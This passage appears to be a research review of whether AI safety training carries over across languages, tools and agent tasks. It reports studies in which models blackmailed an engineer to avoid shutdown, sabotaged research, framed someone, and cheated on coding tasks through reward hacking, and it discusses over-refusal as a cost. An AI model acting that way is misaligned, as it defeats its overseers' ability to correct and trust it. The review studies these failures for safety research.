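For some models, a prompt may be a simpler remedy than training. In a separate test without training, the researchers added a safety warning to the system prompt and discouraged unsafe calls in the tool's description. Harmful calls fell by 16 points in Llama 3.1 8B, nearly as much as with training, and by 36 points in Hermes 3.

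### Training in one language or twelve

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested how well refusals learned in some languages carry over to others. They started with two Llama models whose refusal direction had already been removed and trained copies on pairs of answers to harmful requests, where the preferred answer was always a refusal. The training sets differed in which of 12 European languages they included. They tested the models on 1,400 other harmful requests in each language.

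The table shows the share of harmful requests that got harmful answers. The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The others are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which the study counts as low-resource although they have far more text than a language such as Hmong.

| Training data | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
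|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues found that training in English alone eliminated 87% of the 70B model's harmful answers in the low-resource languages, but the model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. They conclude that English alone is not enough, which is true of this model. They also state that training in the full set of languages worked best for both models, but in their own results the 8B model did better with English alone, averaging 2.5% harmful answers compared with 3.5% for the full set.

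The full set also has twelve times as many examples as the English set, so its advantage in the 70B model could come from the amount of data. Training on 2,889 examples spread across all twelve languages would have tested the effect of language variety separately.

The researchers trained separate copies of the 8B model on one language each, using the same amount of training data for every copy. Averaged over all twelve test languages, the rate of harmful answers was 2.5% after training in English, 3.5% after French and 20.8% after Latvian. Refusals seem to carry over further when the model learns them in a language it knows well. On the Latvian test, the rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training, so a developer with a small budget might protect Latvian users better with English examples than with Latvian ones.

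Refusals often carried over well between related languages. After training in Slovak, the model gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests in Czech but 17.5% in Latvian. After training in Spanish, the rates were 1.9% in Portuguese and 23.8% in Latvian. But after training in Latvian, the rate in Lithuanian, a closely related language, was 18.0%, three times the rate after training in French.

These results may overstate how well refusals carry over, because the models had been through Meta's safety training before someone removed their refusals. The removal was also incomplete. In German, for example, the 8B model avoided giving harmful answers to 74% of requests before the new training. Training on English examples may have repaired refusals that had once worked in many languages, which could be easier than teaching a model to refuse for the first time. The comparison between model sizes is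 also uncertain, because the paper describes both models as Llama 3.1 but its link for the 8B model leads to a community-made variant called NeuralDaredevil.

### Chat training that did not reach agent tasks

In these two experiments, the test requests were openly harmful, like those in the training. Carry-over is harder to achieve when an agent misbehaves unprompted. For example, MacDiarmid and colleagues could correct their misaligned model in chat but not in agent tasks. Their Anthropic paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), traces the problem to coding tasks, where the model learned to cheat by getting rewards without doing the work properly. It then began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage.

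A developer that checked this model only in chat would have concluded that the chat training had worked. More varied safety training did reduce the misalignment, so the chat training probably failed because it was too narrow.

Anthropic found a similar gap in its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour for those models had consisted of chats without tools. The researchers think the models had not learned how to behave as agents and relied on what they had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

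To support this account, the researchers changed the AI's name in one of the fictional tests. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI wasn't named Claude, which suggests that some of its safety training was tied to the Claude character. Companies often give their assistants other names, so this could matter in ordinary products too.

The researchers also considered whether Anthropic's other training had caused the misbehaviour, but largely ruled this out because behaviour kept improving during further reinforcement learning. However, this reinforcement learning used tasks meant to reduce harm, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effects of training meant to improve skills.

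In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues tested more varied safety training. They kept the users' messages from existing training but added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to some of them. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present. Even so, the model improved faster on tests in which an agent acts alone. Kutasov and colleagues call the reduction in misbehaviour substantial in the post's introduction but call the improvement small in its results section. They changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the experiment does not show which of them helped.

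### Training on actions and on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* compares the effects of different kinds of training data on Claude Sonnet 4. The test put the model in three fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often it did so.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
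| Similar situations, in which the AI declines to misbehave | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Chats advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In both the second and third rows, the AI always declined to misbehave, but in the third its answers also discussed the ethics of the choice. Comparing the two rows therefore shows the effect of including the reasons for the action. The results were similar when Kutasov and colleagues gave every training set the same number of examples, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

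However, the actions described in the answers may have changed along with the reasons. To get these answers, the researchers temporarily gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open about what it was doing and to leave final decisions to humans. In one example, the model then planned to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. So the better training data may have taught the model to act differently as well as to explain itself.

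The advice data was less like the test. In it, the user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma, and the model only wrote a reply, while in the test it acted through tools. Training on the advice data still matched the best result from the test-like data, using about 1/28 as many tokens.

The content of the advice mattered much more than its format. In the full method, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of the tests, hardly less often than before the training.

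Training on test-like situations also did less for behaviour elsewhere than training on advice. It did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic had used test-like data in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

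A good score after training on test-like cases can thus mislead a developer, because the test no longer reveals a problem that persists elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues say the same of their own results, cautioning that Opus 4.5's score of 0% does not guarantee safety in other situations.

A related method trains models to recall written safety rules and reason about them before answering. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that this makes models more resistant to jailbreaks and less likely to break rules covertly. Like the advice data, the method teaches the model how to reach a decision as well as which one to make.

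### Stories about well-behaved AI

Developers can also teach values through documents that resemble pretraining text. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well and on documents about Claude's constitution. The model's blackmail rate in tests fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted when models trained on constitution documents then went through reinforcement learning aimed at reducing harm.

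OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers took a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini reasoning model and trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which an AI makes a good choice, a second on documents in which the AI makes a bad choice, and a third on neither. All three then had further training in maths, coding and reasoning.

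On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies ranked as expected, with the first behaving best. In most of the chat tests, the first two did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. In agent tests, which included impossible coding tasks that test whether a model will cheat, all three had about the same average score. On some tests, the copy trained on bad behaviour did better than the one trained on good behaviour. OpenAI suggests that reading about misbehaviour of either kind might make it easier for a model to learn from later training, but has no firm explanation.

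The two companies' results may differ because of the training that followed the documents. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, while Anthropic's models also got some examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. The documents might help mainly by making later safety training more effective. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's documents gave a detailed picture of the character the model was supposed to have. Nobody has tested either explanation by swapping the two companies' documents or later training. The amount of data does not explain the difference, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and Anthropic got an effect from 14 million tokens of stories. A lack of reasons in OpenAI's documents does not fully explain it either, because they also described why the AI made its choice.

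In December 2026, Lindsey, of Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement based on Anthropic's experience rather than the result of one experiment, but it is a reason not to treat the success of the advice data as typical. Lindsey's team now puts more effort into predicting how training will affect a model's alignment, partly because Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems.

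Safety training seems to carry over more dependably when the test is similar to the training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 design training against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced these faults on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. But these tests measured the same faults the training had targeted, so they were closer to the training than a test of agents is to a chat about ethics.

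### What the training costs

Few of these studies fully measured the drawbacks of the training. The retrieval pilot found the most serious ones because it included harmless requests on the new surface. Those requests were only for summaries, though, so a model that passed might still refuse legitimate questions about a sensitive subject.

Krasnodębska and colleagues found almost no loss of knowledge. Average scores on a multilingual version of MMLU changed by less than half a point in both models. But their main safety tests contained only harmful requests, and every training example rewarded a refusal, so the low rates of harmful answers could partly reflect a tendency to refuse harmless requests too.

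Their English-only training also made the 8B model much less likely to answer in the user's language, with drops of nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model did not have this problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the safest of the finished models they tested, almost always refused with the same English sentence, whatever language the user wrote in. An English refusal still prevents harm, but it is less helpful to someone who cannot read it. The repetition also suggests that a model can reuse a fixed refusal for prompts in a new language without learning to explain itself in that language.

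OpenAI found no significant differences in science and coding skills between its three copies. *Teaching Claude Why* gives no figures for lost skill or over-refusal, so it does not show whether the advice data also made Claude too cautious as an agent.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that realistic agent tasks for training take more work to build, more computing power to run and more effort to score than pairs of short answers. This makes the advice data attractive if its benefits hold up. Developers can also avoid part of the problem in other ways, for example by training models to recover after starting a harmful answer, or by filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data so that no surface can expose it.

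### Separating breadth of data from kind of data

The results do not fit a simple ranking in which reasons carry over further than actions, and actions further than phrases. Nawal and colleagues trained models on little more than stock phrases of refusal, and harmful tool calls fell by up to 61.5 points. Training Claude on the right action in situations much like the test reduced misbehaviour by only 7 points, although the starting rate was lower. OpenAI's documents included reasons but had no clear effect on agents.

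The experiments also differed in what changed between training and test. In the retrieval pilot, the requests stayed openly harmful and only the form of the response changed. In the language study, only the language changed. Between the advice data and the blackmail test, both the surface and the model's role changed, as the model went from advising someone facing a temptation to facing it itself. There is no common scale for comparing the sizes of these changes.

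Two experiments by Kutasov and colleagues come close to separating the effect of the data's breadth from the effect of its kind. Adding reasons to examples of the same kind of situation changed the kind of data and had a large effect. Adding unused tools to the same user messages broadened the data and had a small effect. The sizes of these effects are not directly comparable, because the first experiment trained the model to imitate examples and the second used reinforcement learning.

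A better experiment would use one model and vary both whether refusals give reasons and how wide a range of settings the training covers. Researchers could train four copies on the same number of examples. Two copies would train on chat alone, one with plain refusals and the other with refusals that give reasons. The other two would train on the same two kinds of refusal, spread across chat, tools and several languages. Researchers would then test all four on a surface that none of the training covered, such as a graphical desktop. The table gives invented rates of harmful actions on that surface.

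| Training surfaces | Plain refusals | Refusals with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 40% | 24% |
| Chat, tools and several languages | 28% | 10% |

The effect of each factor is its average benefit across the two versions of the other:

**effect of reasons = ((40 − 24) + (28 − 10)) / 2 = 17 points**

**effect of breadth = ((40 − 28) + (24 − 10)) / 2 = 13 points**

In this invented case, both factors help, and reasons help slightly more. If reasons helped only when the training was also broad, the two columns in the top row would differ little.

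Reasons make answers longer, so a copy trained with reasons would get more tokens than one trained on the same number of examples without them. Repeating the experiment with equal token counts would show whether length explains the benefit. Each copy would need several training runs, since the random seed alone can change the result, as it did for Fraser and colleagues. Testing each copy on harmless desktop tasks would show whether it had become safer or had just stopped acting, as Granite did.

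Nawal and colleagues propose a related comparison for tools, which would train models on written refusals, decisions about tool calls, or both, with equal amounts of training. If written refusals worked as well as the other two, developers could keep doing most of their safety training in chat. Otherwise, they would need to include tool decisions in the training and then test the model with tools it had not seen.
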